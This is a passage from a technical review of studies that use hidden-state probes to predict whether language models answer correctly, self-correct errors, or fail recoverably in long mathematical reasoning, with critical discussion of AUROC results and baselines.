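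A second group of methods predicts how much a model's samples differ, using semantic entropy. This is the entropy of the answers after grouping them by meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as the same answer. Computing it requires several samples per question. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) reduces the number of samples needed for the same performance by 41 per cent on average. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) avoids sampling in use by training a linear probe to predict from one hidden state whether the semantic entropy is high or low. Some of these probes read the hidden state before the model starts to answer.

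Like other measures of agreement, semantic entropy doesn't show whether the model can reach a right answer. Question A has 5 right samples and 11 wrong ones. If the wrong ones all agree, its semantic entropy is 0.90 bits, the same as for a question whose 16 samples split 11 to 5 between two wrong answers.

### A property of the question or of the model

A predictor of success might estimate how hard a question is for any model, or whether one particular model can answer it. Kadavath and colleagues tested this on TriviaQA with two 12-billion-parameter models that had the same design but different training text. On the 650 questions that only the first model answered correctly, the average predicted chance of success was 0.463 for the first model and 0.409 for the second. On the 826 questions that only the second model answered correctly, the averages were 0.408 for the first model and 0.477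 for the second. Each predictor rated its own model's successes 5 to 7 points higher than the other predictor did, which is evidence that the predictions reflect the particular model's abilities to a small degree.

Sadeghi and Becker provide similar evidence with linear probes. They fitted a linear map between the hidden states of two models on ordinary Wikipedia text, and used it to apply one model's probe to the other. A transferred probe kept 89 to 96 per cent of the above-chance AUROC of the second model's own probe. For example, Llama's probe predicted Qwen's labels with an AUROC of 0.910, compared with 0.945 for Qwen's own probe. Much of the signal is therefore common to both models. This shared signal could well be the obscurity of the subject, since the researchers deliberately mixed famous and little-known subjects. The paper compares the probe only with first-token entropy, so it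 does not rule out difficulty as a confound. A predictor that used the subject's popularity might explain much of the result.

### Mathematics and code

Lugoloobi and colleagues used a linear regression on a model's hidden state near the end of the prompt to predict how often the model would solve a mathematics problem, before it had written any of the long chain of reasoning that success depends on. They estimated success rates from 50 samples per problem for small Qwen-based models and from five for GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI with low, medium and high reasoning settings.

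They tested it on problems from the AMC, a school mathematics competition, for which student results provide a separate measure of difficulty. They measured success by rank correlation, which is 1 when two lists have the same order and 0 when their orders are unrelated.

| Predicted quantity | Qwen2.5-Math (1.5B and 7B) | GPT-OSS low | GPT-OSS medium | GPT-OSS high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty for students | 0.85 and 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
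| Model's own success rate | 0.64 and 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Own success rate, from the question's words only | 0.47 and 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.25 |

The hidden states thus predict how hard students found a problem better than they predict how often the model will solve it. Part of the difference probably comes from the labels, since the student ratings summarise many exam results, while five samples from GPT-OSS can give only six different success rates.

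Lugoloobi and colleagues also trained probes on yes-or-no outcomes, which for GPT-OSS meant whether a majority vote of five samples would be right. Averaged over three mathematics datasets, moving from low to high reasoning raised the vote's accuracy from 87 to 92 per cent but lowered the probe's AUROC from 0.78 to 0.64. A small nonlinear network scored 0.76 on the high setting, which suggests that the information was still there but harder for a linear probe to read. But on the AMC success rates, the same kind of network did much worse than the linear probe, with a correlation of 0.11 against 0.40. Alternatively, the probe's AUROC may have fallen because longer reasoning leaves more of the outcome to be decided after the prompt.

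The target for code is whether any of five programs succeeds. This is close to the label for a recoverable error, but it also counts problems solved at the first attempt. For Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, a predictor that used only the words of the problem had an AUROC of 0.86, which makes the probe's 0.91 less impressive. When Qwen2.5-1.5B answered mathematics problems greedily, question length predicted success better than the probe did, with an AUROC of 0.73 against 0.68.

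Even an imperfect estimate can save money. Lugoloobi and colleagues trained a separate probe for each of five options (two 7-billion-parameter models and the three GPT-OSS settings) and sent each problem to the one with the highest value of

predicted success − λ × cost

where λ now sets how much cost matters. Suppose that λ is 0.3 and that a cheap and an expensive model have costs of 0.1 and 1. On a problem with predicted success of 0.85 and 0.95, the cheap model wins by 0.82 to 0.65. On a harder problem with 0.30 and 0.90, the expensive one wins by 0.60 to 0.27. On MATH, this rule matched the 92 per cent accuracy of GPT-OSS on its high setting at about 70 per cent lower cost. On AIME 2025, which has only 30 problems, it matched the best option at 37 per cent lower cost.

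These probes were trained on mathematics or code. *No Answer Needed* (Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues, 2025) found that probes trained on trivia transfer much less well, in tests on six models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. It used a correctness probe, trained on one greedy answer per question, whose weights were the difference between the average hidden states at the end of correctly and incorrectly answered questions. Trained on TriviaQA, the probe had an AUROC of 0.73 to 0.83 on new trivia questions, 0.73 to 0.88 on which country a city is in, and 0.68 to 0.83 on the birth years of notable people.

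On GSM8K the same probe scored between 0.50 and 0.60, and training it on more trivia questions did not help. It did transfer to bare arithmetic such as "What is 5 plus 2?", with an AUROC of 0.78 to 0.86, so the failure has more to do with reasoning about word problems than with numbers. Probes trained on GSM8K did reasonably well on other GSM8K problems, so the hidden states do carry a signal there, but in a different direction from the one for trivia. The models solved only 11 to 44 per cent of the GSM8K problems, which suggests that the prompt led to little written reasoning. The result may not apply to models that reason at length.

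Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues also noticed that questions answered with "I don't know" had the lowest scores, below those with other wrong answers, although they had labelled both as incorrect when training the probe. This fits the PopQA results, where the probe was much better at detecting abstentions than at sorting errors.

### One score for every attempt

All samples on a question start from the same hidden state at the end of the prompt, so a probe on that state gives them all the same score and can at best estimate the question's success rate.

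A probe that reads only the prompt can predict recoverability well without seeing the model's attempt. Samples are independent draws, so if p, the chance that one sample is right, were known exactly, a wrong attempt would give no more information about the next 16. The chance that they include a right answer would be 1 − (1 − p)^16. This chance rises with p, so ranking wrong answers by p is the best possible ranking. If a probe could estimate p perfectly from the prompt, a probe at the final answer could not improve the prediction.

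None of the probes discussed here comes close to estimating p perfectly, so a trace can reveal something about p that a linear probe missed in the prompt. For example, if a long solution uses the right method and fails only in the last multiplication, the model can probably solve the problem on another attempt.

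## The signal just after an answer and self-correction

A hidden state read after the answer, unlike one read at the end of the prompt, can reflect how well the answer fits the question. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, a 2026 paper from Google DeepMind, uses such a hidden state to predict which wrong answers a model will correct when it answers again.

### An answer, a verdict and a second answer

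Gemma 3 27B answered 7,227 TriviaQA questions by greedy decoding. The first prompt asked for a confidence rating from "No chance" to "Almost certain" and forbade reasoning, so answers were typically one to three tokens long. A second prompt showed the model the question and its own answer and asked for a Y or N verdict on whether the answer was correct. A third prompt added the verdict and asked what the model believed the correct answer was. GPT-4o graded the original answer and the one given to the third prompt against the answer key.

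Accuracy rose from 75.5 per cent for the first answers to 79.2 per cent for the second. The model approved 98 per cent of its right answers, but also 68 per cent of its wrong ones. It rejected 540 of its 1,764 wrong answers and changed nearly all of those. It also changed 27 per cent of the wrong answers it had approved. In total, it changed 856 wrong answers, and about a third of them became right.

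In the second prompt, a newline follows the model's answer, and the researchers read the hidden state at that token. This state can reflect the question and the answer but not the request for a verdict, which comes later. Because the newline isn't part of the answer, its hidden state gives a cleaner view of any evaluation of the answer than the last answer token's does.

In an earlier study, *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (2026), Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues found that the newline's hidden state explained 38 per cent of the variation in Gemma's stated confidence, while six measures of token probability together explained 10 per cent. When they copied the newline's hidden state from a question with low stated confidence into one with high stated confidence, the model's stated confidence fell, although the question and answer stayed the same.

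### First-order and second-order confidence

The experiment tests a theory from the study of human decisions. Fleming and Daw (2017), in *Self-Evaluation of Decision-Making*, consider a person who judges whether a stimulus moves left (d = −1) or right (d = 1). The person's evidence x equals d plus random noise with standard deviation σ, and the person answers "right" if x is above zero. In a first-order model, confidence comes from the same x. If both directions are equally common and the noise follows a normal distribution, then

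P(d = 1 | x) = 1/(1 + exp(−2x/σ²))

With σ = 1 and x = 0.3, the person answers "right" with a confidence of 0.65. Confidence can't fall below 0.5, because any x that made "left" more likely would also have changed the answer. The person can therefore be unsure of the answer just given but can't conclude that it was wrong.

A second-order model adds separate evidence y, which may be correlated with x, and bases confidence on y and the answer given. Suppose x is again 0.3 but y is −1.5, with independent noise of the same size. From y alone, the chance that the stimulus moved right is 0.05. The answer is also evidence, since this person answers "right" 84 per cent of the time when the stimulus moves right and 16 per cent when it moves left. Including the answer raises the chance to 0.21, still well below 0.5, so the person detects the error.

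For a language model, the first-order signal is the token probabilities that produced the answer. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* argues that a purely first-order model could not detect its errors, because greedy decoding always picks the most probable token. This argument works for a choice between two options but not for open questions. For example, if a model answers with a name that it gave a probability of 0.3, and it spread the rest over many other names, the token probabilities alone show that the answer is probably wrong.

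Comparing how well different signals predict the verdict gives better evidence. Among Gemma's wrong answers, token probabilities predicted the verdict with an AUROC of 0.53, barely above chance, while stated confidence reached 0.70. The verdict therefore depends on more than the probabilities of the answer's tokens. But Fleming and Daw also describe an intermediate model, in which confidence combines the original evidence with evidence that arrives after the decision. This model can also explain how a system comes to judge its own answer wrong. Since a language model processes its answer further at the newline, the intermediate model may fit these results as well as the second-order model does.

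Token probabilities can also be a sound measure of confidence. In *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) gave models simple visual choices, such as which of two patches has more contrast. With Qwen 2.5 7B, the gap between the numbers z for the two answers predicted correctness even among images of equal difficulty. As the images became easier, the gap grew for right answers and shrank for wrong ones, as expected if the gap measures noisy evidence. This pattern disappeared in complex visual reasoning, although the gap still predicted correctness there. Fleming and Daw show that all three of their models can produce the pattern, so it isn't evidence for one of them over the others.

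### Predicting the verdict and the correction

The probes were penalised logistic regressions, scored by five-fold cross-validation. Each question appeared only once, so no question was in both the training and test data. The table compares the probes with the best combination of behavioural signals. These signals are the answer's token probabilities, the stated confidence and, for the last two predictions, how strongly the model preferred Y to N. The Gemma probes read layer 30 of 62 and the Qwen probes layer 20 of 28.

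| Model and task | Prediction | Wrong answers | Behavioural signals | Newline probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B, TriviaQA | Verdict on a wrong answer | 1,764 | 0.715 | 0.958 |
| Gemma 3 27B, TriviaQA | Whether the model changes a wrong answer | 1,764 | 0.901 | 0.921 |
| Gemma 3 27B, TriviaQA | Whether a changed answer becomes right | 856 | 0.475 | 0.614 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, TriviaQA | Verdict on a wrong answer | 1,452 | 0.646 | 0.917 |
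| Qwen 2.5 7B, TriviaQA | Whether a changed answer becomes right | 741 | 0.575 | 0.679 |
| Gemma 3 27B, MNLI | Whether a changed answer becomes right | 663 | 0.512 | 0.862 |

The probe predicts the verdict on wrong answers very well, although a figure in the paper gives 0.892 instead of 0.958 for what appears to be the same comparison. But the verdict is the model's own next output, not the ground truth. Across all questions, the verdict probe's score correlated at 0.91 with the strength of the verdict but only at 0.46 with whether the answer was right.

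Predicting a successful correction is closer to predicting recoverability. The comparison has to leave out unchanged answers because a wrong answer that stays the same can't become right. On all 1,764 wrong answers, the behavioural signals reached an AUROC of 0.724, largely because they predict whether the model will change its answer. Among the 856 changed answers, they fell to chance, while the probe scored 0.614. The paper gives no confidence intervals for these AUROCs. About a third of the changes were successful, so the 95 per cent margin of error is about 0.04 by a standard approximation. The probe is therefore very likely better than chance, but it misorders nearly four in ten pairs of a successful and an unsuccessful change.

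The newline was not clearly better than the last answer token. The two gave similar results in Qwen, but in Gemma the newline did better on the wrong answers that the model had approved. For those answers, it predicted a later change with an AUROC of 0.867, compared with 0.795 for the last answer token and 0.556 for behavioural signals.

Qwen answered 3,500 questions, and its accuracy rose from 58.5 to 63.2 per cent. Its correction probe did somewhat better than Gemma's, with a margin of error of about 0.05 by the same approximation.

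MNLI is a test in which the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The researchers used only "neutral" items, 3,395 in all, because the model rarely changed its answer on the others. The high AUROC of 0.862 is hard to compare with the trivia results because only two labels remain once the model rejects a wrong one, so a random guess would be right half the time. The model's corrections also succeeded about 90 per cent of the time, leaving only about 70 failures for the probe to identify.

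### Does the model know which errors it can fix?

*How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* concludes that the newline's hidden state encodes whether the model "has the knowledge to fix" an error. An AUROC of 0.614 is far too low to support that claim.

Visible text may account for much of this score. A predictor using only the words and lengths of the question and answer predicted whether the second answer was correct with an AUROC of 0.585. The paper calls this near chance, but doesn't say whether it covers all questions or only the changed wrong answers. If it covers only the changed answers, the probe's AUROC is about 0.03 higher, which is within its margin of error. In a separate test, adding the text features to the behavioural signals did not improve predictions, but the behavioural signals alone were at chance on the changed answers.

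The probe may also be detecting easy questions. The control probe is at the third token of the question, where the model has read almost nothing, so it can't show how much the full question reveals. A probe at the end of the question would be a much better control. Adding the main probe's score to the behavioural signals and the model's success rate over 20 samples per question did raise the AUROC for predicting a correct second answer, from 0.915 to 0.934. But a baseline that high was almost certainly computed on all the questions, most of which the model answered correctly both times. The paper reports no such test for the 856 wrong answers that the model changed.

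The paper also reports that the weights of the verdict probe are almost perpendicular to those of a probe for the success rate. This comparison doesn't include the correction probe, and probes with perpendicular weights can still give related scores. For example, if two entries of the hidden state always have the same value, a probe that reads only the first gives the same scores as a probe that reads only the second, even though their weights are perpendicular.

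In another experiment, the model judged GPT-4o's wrong answers to 1,929 questions, which the prompt attributed to a "candidate". The newline probe predicted whether the model would replace such an answer with the right one, with an AUROC of 0.81 to 0.86. The model had already answered most of these questions correctly by itself, so the probe could achieve these seemingly stronger results by detecting which questions the model knows rather than whether it can fix its own mistakes.

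The correction probe did not transfer between tasks either. Its AUROC was 0.547 when it was trained on TriviaQA and tested on changed wrong answers in MNLI, and 0.477 in the other direction. The paper attributes this to the different knowledge needed to fix a trivia answer and to relabel a pair of sentences. That is plausible, but it means the probe does not detect a general sign that an error is fixable.

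Succeeding on a second answer is also different from succeeding under resampling. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.3 and a wrong one 0.6. Greedy decoding returns the wrong answer, and the model may well repeat it when asked again, although 16 samples would almost certainly include the right one. A model may also reach a right answer on its second try that 16 short samples would never have included, because the first prompt forbade reasoning but the third did not, and the second answers often contained reasoning. The paper argues that the gain in accuracy must come from the model's evaluation of its answer, because greedy decoding excludes lucky draws. However, a new prompt and room to reason could produce part of the gain.

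A direct test could use the 20 samples per question to divide the 1,764 wrong answers into recoverable and unreached errors, then check whether a probe at the newline can separate them. The paper uses the samples only as a control.

### Restoring and removing the hidden state

To find out whether the verdict actually depends on the newline's hidden state, the researchers altered Gemma's hidden states on 1,000 questions. They measured error detection with a quantity called d′:

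d′ = z(share of right answers approved) − z(share of wrong answers approved)

Here z converts a share into the matching point on a standard normal curve. Approval rates of 98 and 68 per cent give 2.05 − 0.47, or about 1.6. A d′ of zero means the model approves wrong answers as often as right ones.

In the first experiment, the researchers replaced the initial vectors of the answer's tokens with averages from other questions. This hid the answer from the model, and d′ fell from 1.17 to 0.09. They then restored the original hidden state at one token after one layer, a method called activation patching. Restoring the newline at layer 30 raised d′ to 0.89, recovering about 74 per cent of the loss. Restoring the last answer token at layer 15 recovered all of it. Restoring the token just after the newline had no effect, even though a probe could also predict the verdict from that token.

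The second experiment left the answer intact and ablated hidden states, replacing them with an average. Ablating the newline had almost no effect on d′ at any layer. Ablating the last answer token eliminated error detection in the early and middle layers, with d′ falling to −0.21 at layer 22. At layer 27, d′ was 0.31 when both positions were ablated, compared with 0.82 for the last answer token alone. The newline can therefore supply the information for a verdict, but error detection doesn't depend on it while the last answer token is intact. Qwen showed the same pattern. Its d′ fell only from 1.44 to 0.83 when its answers were hidden, probably because the question alone indicates how likely an error is.

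These experiments measured only the verdict. They didn't test whether restoring or removing the newline's hidden state changes how often the second answer is right, so they provide evidence that the model uses the signal to detect errors, but not that it uses it to correct them.

### Stated confidence and internal signals

Later work suggests that the signal just after an answer mostly reflects whether the model will stand by it. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, had Gemma 4 31B answer multiple-choice questions and later decide whether to give each answer to a user or say "I don't know". A linear probe just after the answer predicted this decision with an AUROC of about 0.94, but predicted whether the answer was correct with an AUROC of only 0.66. Stated confidence also predicted the decision better than correctness, with an AUROC that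 was 0.16 higher on average across eight models. The newline probe's results on TriviaQA are consistent with this, since the probe predicted the model's verdict on wrong answers far better than it predicted whether a correction would succeed.

*The Knowing-Saying Gap* finds a similar split with errors that the researchers inserted. They wrote 500 arithmetic problems with two to four steps and replaced the answer to an earlier step with a wrong one, for example by adding 1, multiplying it by ten or using the wrong operation. The model then continued from the altered text. The researchers tested whether a linear probe at the last token of the prompt, before the model wrote its next step, could detect the inserted error. They also tested whether the same probe's score predicted a failure, meaning a final answer that was wrong with the inserted error but right without it.

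| Model | Layer | Detecting the error: best output signal | Detecting the error: probe | Predicting failure: probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 11 of 28 | 0.574 | 0.985 | 0.49 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15 of 32 | 0.622 | 0.993 | 0.53 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 22 of 36 | 0.587 | 0.994 | 0.51 |
| Qwen3-4B | 23 of 36 | 0.637 | 0.990 | 0.47 |
| Qwen3-4B, thinking mode | 19 of 36 | 0.694 | 0.989 | 0.50 |

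The detection result held when all versions of a problem were kept in the same part of the split, and a probe trained on four types of error detected the fifth with an AUROC of at least 0.91. The models' words gave almost no hint of the errors. The four standard models never hedged, and when asked to rate their confidence, they almost always gave extreme values. Answers with very high and very low ratings were wrong about equally often.

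The failure result is weaker evidence than it looks. The researchers trained the probe to detect inserted errors, not to predict failures, so the hidden state may contain information about failure that the probe's score misses. The models also solved only 23 to 31 per cent of the unaltered problems in standard mode. Under the paper's definition, a problem that the model gets wrong both with and without the inserted error doesn't count as a failure, so most of the comparison class consists of problems that were too hard from the start. The percentages for Qwen3-4B are consistent with 86 problems per condition, of which it solved about 25 without an inserted error. With so few possible failures, the margin of error on the AUROC is probably above 0.1, so a signal as modest as Gemma's 0.614 could easily go undetected.

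Thinking mode, in which Qwen3-4B writes out its reasoning before answering, barely changed the probe's detection score. But the model's accuracy fell from 29.1 to 12.8 per cent on unaltered problems and from 27.9 to 1.2 per cent on those with an inserted error. The paper presents this as evidence that the internal signal persists while the output gets worse. However, the thinking traces averaged only about 90 tokens, which is very short for this kind of model, so a length limit may have cut many of them off before the answer.

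Longer reasoning had the opposite effect in Podolak and Verma's *Read Your Own Mind*. When they made DeepSeek R1-32B write a long chain of reasoning before its final answer, its stated confidence became much more informative, even on simple factual questions. They suggest that the reasoning lets the model explore its possible answers, much as repeated sampling does.

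## Failure types in long mathematical reasoning

Most of the experiments so far involve a short answer or a few lines of arithmetic. On a hard mathematics problem, a reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before it answers, and a promising attempt can fail at any point. Subhnil and colleagues generated rollouts from partial traces to find when the models could no longer reach the right answer, then tested whether probes could identify the kind of failure from the models' hidden states. Their study comes closest to testing whether probes can tell recoverable errors from unreached ones in long reasoning, although most of its probes are not linear.

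### Rollouts from partial traces

The models were the 4- and 8-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3 in thinking mode. Of the 35,854 problems, 32,031 came from the harder part of DeepMath-103K, a large collection of mathematics problems, and 3,823 from levels 4 and 5 of the MATH training set. Each model generated four traces per problem, or eight for 146 of them, for a total of 144,000 traces per model. The temperature was 0.7 and the limit was about 16,000 tokens. The smaller model got 20 per cent of its traces wrong and the larger one 17 per cent.

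The researchers cut each trace at blank lines and merged neighbouring pieces until every step had at least 400 tokens. A prefix is the problem plus the steps up to some point. From each prefix they measured, the model generated eight rollouts, one by greedy decoding and seven at a temperature of 0.7. The rollout rate is the share of rollouts that ended in the right answer. The researchers measured it at steps 0, 1 and 2 and at every second step after that, and remeasured some prefixes with 16 rollouts. Step 0 is the bare problem, so a rollout from there is a new attempt at the whole problem.

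Rollout rates rise and fall along a trace, because a model can take a wrong turn and later correct it. A single low rate therefore doesn't show that the answer is out of reach. Subhnil and colleagues instead use the best reachable value, which is the highest rollout rate at a given step or any later one:

V*(t) = max V(t′) over all t′ ≥ t

Here V(t′) is the rollout rate at step t′. The best reachable value never rises as the trace goes on, and the trace counts as unrecoverable from the first step where this value is 0.1 or less. One success in 16 rollouts gives 0.0625, which is below this threshold, while one in eight gives 0.125, which is above it.

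Suppose a model writes a ten-step trace that ends in a wrong answer, and the rollouts give these results:

| Step | Correct rollouts | Rollout rate | Best reachable value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 of 8 | 0.375 | 0.625 |
| 1 | 4 of 8 | 0.5 | 0.625 |
| 2 | 0 of 8 | 0 | 0.625 |
| 4 | 5 of 8 | 0.625 | 0.625 |
| 6 | 2 of 8 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 8 | 0 of 8 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 0 of 8 | 0 | 0 |

The rate drops to zero at step 2, but the model has recovered by step 4, so the best reachable value stays at 0.625. The best reachable value first falls to 0.1 or less at step 8. The fatal mistake could be in step 7 or step 8, because there were no rollouts from step 7. A simpler rule from earlier work picks the first step with the lowest rate, which would be step 2 here. In the real data, the two rules chose the same step in only 15 per cent of such traces for the 4B model and 13 per cent for the 8B model.

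This trace is a single-step failure, which Subhnil and colleagues call a PIT, because the model could still have reached the answer until one particular step. If two of the eight rollouts from step 10 had succeeded, it would be a near miss, meaning a wrong trace that stays recoverable to the end. If the rollout success rate had been 0.1 or less at every step from step 0 on, it would be a capability gap, meaning a trace that was unrecoverable from the start.

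### How the types map onto recoverable and unreached errors

Near misses and single-step failures correspond to recoverable errors, and capability gaps to unreached ones. Capability gaps made up 56 per cent of the 4B model's wrong traces and 53 per cent of the 8B model's. Single-step failures made up about 39 and 38 per cent, and near misses the remaining 5 and 9 per cent. In more than four in five of the recoverable errors, the trace had passed a point after which the rollouts almost never succeeded.

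Other studies of reasoning traces also find failures that depend on one bad step. *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) generates alternative continuations from the last sound segment before a failure began. It calls the failure locally recoverable if at least one continuation reaches the right answer, and reports that a substantial share of failures are locally recoverable. *Cliff Tokens* (2026) narrows the bad step down to a single token. In wrong traces with at least one token that seemed to trigger the failure, resampling from just before the first such token recovered far more right answers than resampling from just after it. A trace can still reach the right answer after such a token, as the best reachable value allows. For example, a trace by Qwen3-4B on the first problem of AIME 2025 contained two of these tokens and still ended in the right answer.

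The three types match the two kinds of error closely but not exactly. A recoverable error is one that fresh attempts can fix, but the best reachable value at step 0 also counts success from later prefixes. Suppose all eight rollouts from the bare problem fail, but three of eight succeed from step 4, by which point the trace happens to include a good idea. The trace then counts as recoverable, although starting again would rarely work. Subhnil and colleagues don't report how often this happens.

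The token limits have the opposite effect. The original traces could run to about 16,000 tokens, but each rollout stopped at 4,096, so a problem that takes the model 8,000 tokens to solve can look like a capability gap. The researchers acknowledge that the types depend on these limits and that the capability gap label describes only what the sampled continuations did.

Taking a maximum over many small samples also gives lucky successes more weight. A 20-step trace has 12 tested prefixes and so at least 96 rollouts. If each rollout had a 1 per cent chance of reaching the right answer by luck, there would be a 62 per cent chance of at least one success, and one success in a prefix's eight rollouts is enough to exceed the threshold. The 16-rollout measurements remove some of these flukes, but they cover fewer than a fifth of the prefixes. A second, smaller set of rollouts gives an idea of how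 much the labels vary. Of the 815 traces that the smaller set labelled as single-step failures, the main set labelled 76 as capability gaps and 8 as near misses.

Many of the answers are also easy to guess. Problems whose answer is yes, no or a letter account for 47 per cent of the 4B model's wrong traces. A model that can't solve a yes-or-no problem would still get about half of its rollouts right by guessing, so its wrong traces would look recoverable. A capability gap on such a problem means that the model keeps giving the same wrong answer or that the grader keeps rejecting the right one. The grader sometimes rejected "true" where the key had "yes". Correcting these cases changed the share of each type by at most 0.6 percentage points, but it doesn't address guessing.

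Some of the differences between subjects are hard to explain by ability. On prealgebra problems from MATH, 77 per cent of the 4B model's wrong traces and 71 per cent of the 8B model's counted as capability gaps, compared with 51 and 48 per cent on calculus problems from DeepMath. The prealgebra figures cover only 38 and 30 problems. The models solve most prealgebra problems, so the few they miss may well have a faulty answer key or an answer that the grader can't parse.

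### What the correctness probe missed

The study's first probe is a correctness probe, a small transformer with four layers and 15 to 17 million weights. For each step of a trace, it takes the hidden states of layers 23 and 24 at one token and combines them with those of all earlier steps. The researchers kept all traces for each problem in the same part of the split.

At the last step, the probe separated correct from incorrect traces with an AUROC of 0.81 for both models. A baseline that used only eleven features of the text, such as the frequency of checking and backtracking and the position of the answer, scored 0.78 for the 4B model and 0.77 for the 8B model. The differences are well outside the margin of error but smaller than the 0.05 that the researchers had set in advance as the minimum for crediting the hidden states. Adding the probe's score to the text features raised their AUROC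 by about 0.04, so the probe picks up something these features miss.

The table shows how often the probe gave a wrong trace at least a 50 per cent chance of being right.

| Failure type | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gap | 71.7% | 79.7% |
| Single-step failure | 71.4% | 81.5% |
| Near miss | 49.0% | 46.6% |

These rates depend on the cutoff, so they are less alarming than they look. About 83 per cent of the 8B model's traces are right, so a predictor that scored every trace 0.83 would be perfectly calibrated but miss every error. A higher cutoff would catch more wrong traces of every type but also reject more right ones.

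The comparison between rows matters more, and the first two rows are almost equal. Weighted by their numbers, the two recoverable types together had a miss rate of 69 per cent for the 4B model and 75 per cent for the 8B model, compared with 72 and 80 per cent for capability gaps. The probe was slightly more likely to give a high score to an error that more sampling would not fix. A user who resampled only when the probe gave a wrong answer a high score would do a little worse than chance. These rates use a single cutoff, so they don't rule out a difference at other cutoffs, and Subhnil and colleagues report no AUROC for capability gaps against the other two types.

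Near misses are the exception, perhaps partly because they come from easier problems. In about 59 per cent of them, at least one prefix had a rollout rate above 0.75, against fewer than 20 per cent of single-step failures. But near misses also had a lower miss rate among traces with similar best reachable values at the start. For the 8B model, the miss rate was between 79 and 83 per cent for single-step failures in all four bands of this value, and between 43 and 48 per cent for near misses. After also controlling for trace length, the position of the answer and problem difficulty, the gap was 12.5 percentage points for the 8B model and 3.7 points for the 4B model. The 4B gap was below the 8 points that the researchers had set as the smallest effect worth reporting.

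One possible reason is that a near miss is still unsettled when it ends, since another continuation from the same point can give the right answer, while a single-step failure has usually settled on a wrong answer several steps earlier. The median failing step comes 70 per cent of the way through the trace for the 4B model and 75 per cent for the 8B model, which leaves room for a confident conclusion. If the probe detects whether a trace has settled on an answer as well as whether it is correct, it would approve single-step failures more often. The study doesn't test this explanation.

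A software error makes it unclear exactly what the probe measured. The researchers processed traces in batches and padded the shorter ones to equal length, but did not shift the token positions to match. As a result, each reading comes from up to 512 tokens before the end of its step. For about half of the traces, the reading meant for the last step comes from an earlier one. The scores therefore often reflect the trace shortly before it ends and can't be treated as readings at the final-answer position. The researchers found the error but did not repeat the experiments with corrected positions.

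### The same hidden states in the opposite order

Subhnil and colleagues trained a second network of the same design on the same readings to see whether the pattern came from the hidden states or the training. The target was again the final outcome for correct traces, but for wrong traces it was the rollout rate at each tested step.

The second probe reversed the correctness probe's ranking of the two recoverable types. With the 8B model, the probability of scoring a random single-step failure above a random near miss was 0.76 for the correctness probe and 0.40 for the second probe. With the 4B model, the probabilities were 0.67 and 0.36. The second probe was also slightly worse at its other task, separating right traces from wrong ones, with an AUROC about 0.025 lower.

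The reversal probably follows from the training target. By definition, near misses still have a rollout rate above 0.1 at their last tested step and single-step failures do not, so a probe fitted to rollout rates learns to score near misses higher. The same reasoning applies to a third probe, trained only on the rollout rates of recoverable traces. It separated near misses from single-step failures with an AUROC of 0.91 for both models. The researchers treat that figure as a measure of how well the probe fits its target, and they ran no baseline without hidden states for this comparison.

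They also caution that the first two probes differ in more than their labels. The second could use later steps as well as earlier ones, gave more weight to steps with more rollouts, and trained for a fixed number of passes. They did not run an experiment that changed only the labels, which would show whether the labels explain the difference in results.

A rollout target at the end of the trace doesn't help distinguish recoverable errors from unreached ones. At the last step, the rollout success rate is close to zero for both a capability gap and a single-step failure, so a probe that predicts this rate perfectly would give them the same score. The two differ in whether the model could have solved the problem from the start, so a probe that reads the end of a trace to decide whether to start again needs a label taken from step 0.

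### A classifier trained on the failure type

The study includes one classifier with labels of this kind. It takes one completed wrong trace per problem and predicts whether the problem is a capability gap or a single-step failure. It leaves out near misses, which make up 12 per cent of the recoverable errors for the 4B model and 18 per cent for the 8B model.

Its input comes from transcoders. Each layer of a language model contains an MLP, a component that transforms each token's hidden state separately. A transcoder is another network, trained to approximate one MLP using a much wider vector in which most entries are zero for any given token. Each entry is meant to respond to one recognisable feature of the text. The researchers used published transcoders for layers 19 to 24, which together have 983,040 entries, compared with 15,360 in the hidden states of those layers in the 4B model and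 24,576 in the 8B model. The transcoders approximate the MLPs only roughly, accounting for 34 to 56 per cent of the variation in their outputs.

For each entry, the software sums the values over all tokens of the trace, then replaces the sum with 1 if it falls in the top tenth for the training problems and with 0 otherwise. Truncated singular value decomposition compresses these zeros and ones to 256 numbers, and a logistic regression turns those numbers into a score.

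The twelve baselines use no hidden states. The researchers built six sets of features: the question's text and difficulty rating, the number and lengths of traces, those two sets combined, the trace's text, five statistics of its token probabilities, and all of these together. They fitted each set with logistic regression and with a more flexible method based on decision trees. They repeated five-fold cross-validation six times, each time using whichever baseline did best. The last two rows of the table leave out problems with a known grading defect and, for the 4B model, problems where the chosen trace had a different type from the problem's label.

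| Model and data | Problems | Transcoder classifier | Same method on hidden states | Best baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, all | 1,722 | 0.667 | 0.580 | 0.618 |
| Qwen3-8B, all | 6,372 | 0.721 | 0.646 | 0.666 |
| Qwen3-4B, defects removed | 1,294 | 0.643 | 0.581 | 0.578 |
| Qwen3-8B, defects removed | 5,078 | 0.700 | 0.638 | 0.617 |

Across all problems, the classifier's AUROC exceeded the best baseline's by 0.049 for the 4B model and 0.055 for the 8B model. The researchers counted a gain as evidence of information in the hidden states only if it exceeded 0.05, so only the 8B result qualified. This rule makes the two results look more different than they are. Changing the order of the rows in the data moved a baseline's AUROC by about 0.01, and the 95 per cent interval for every repetition, with either model, included 0.05. All of these intervals also excluded zero, so both models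 show a real but small gain.

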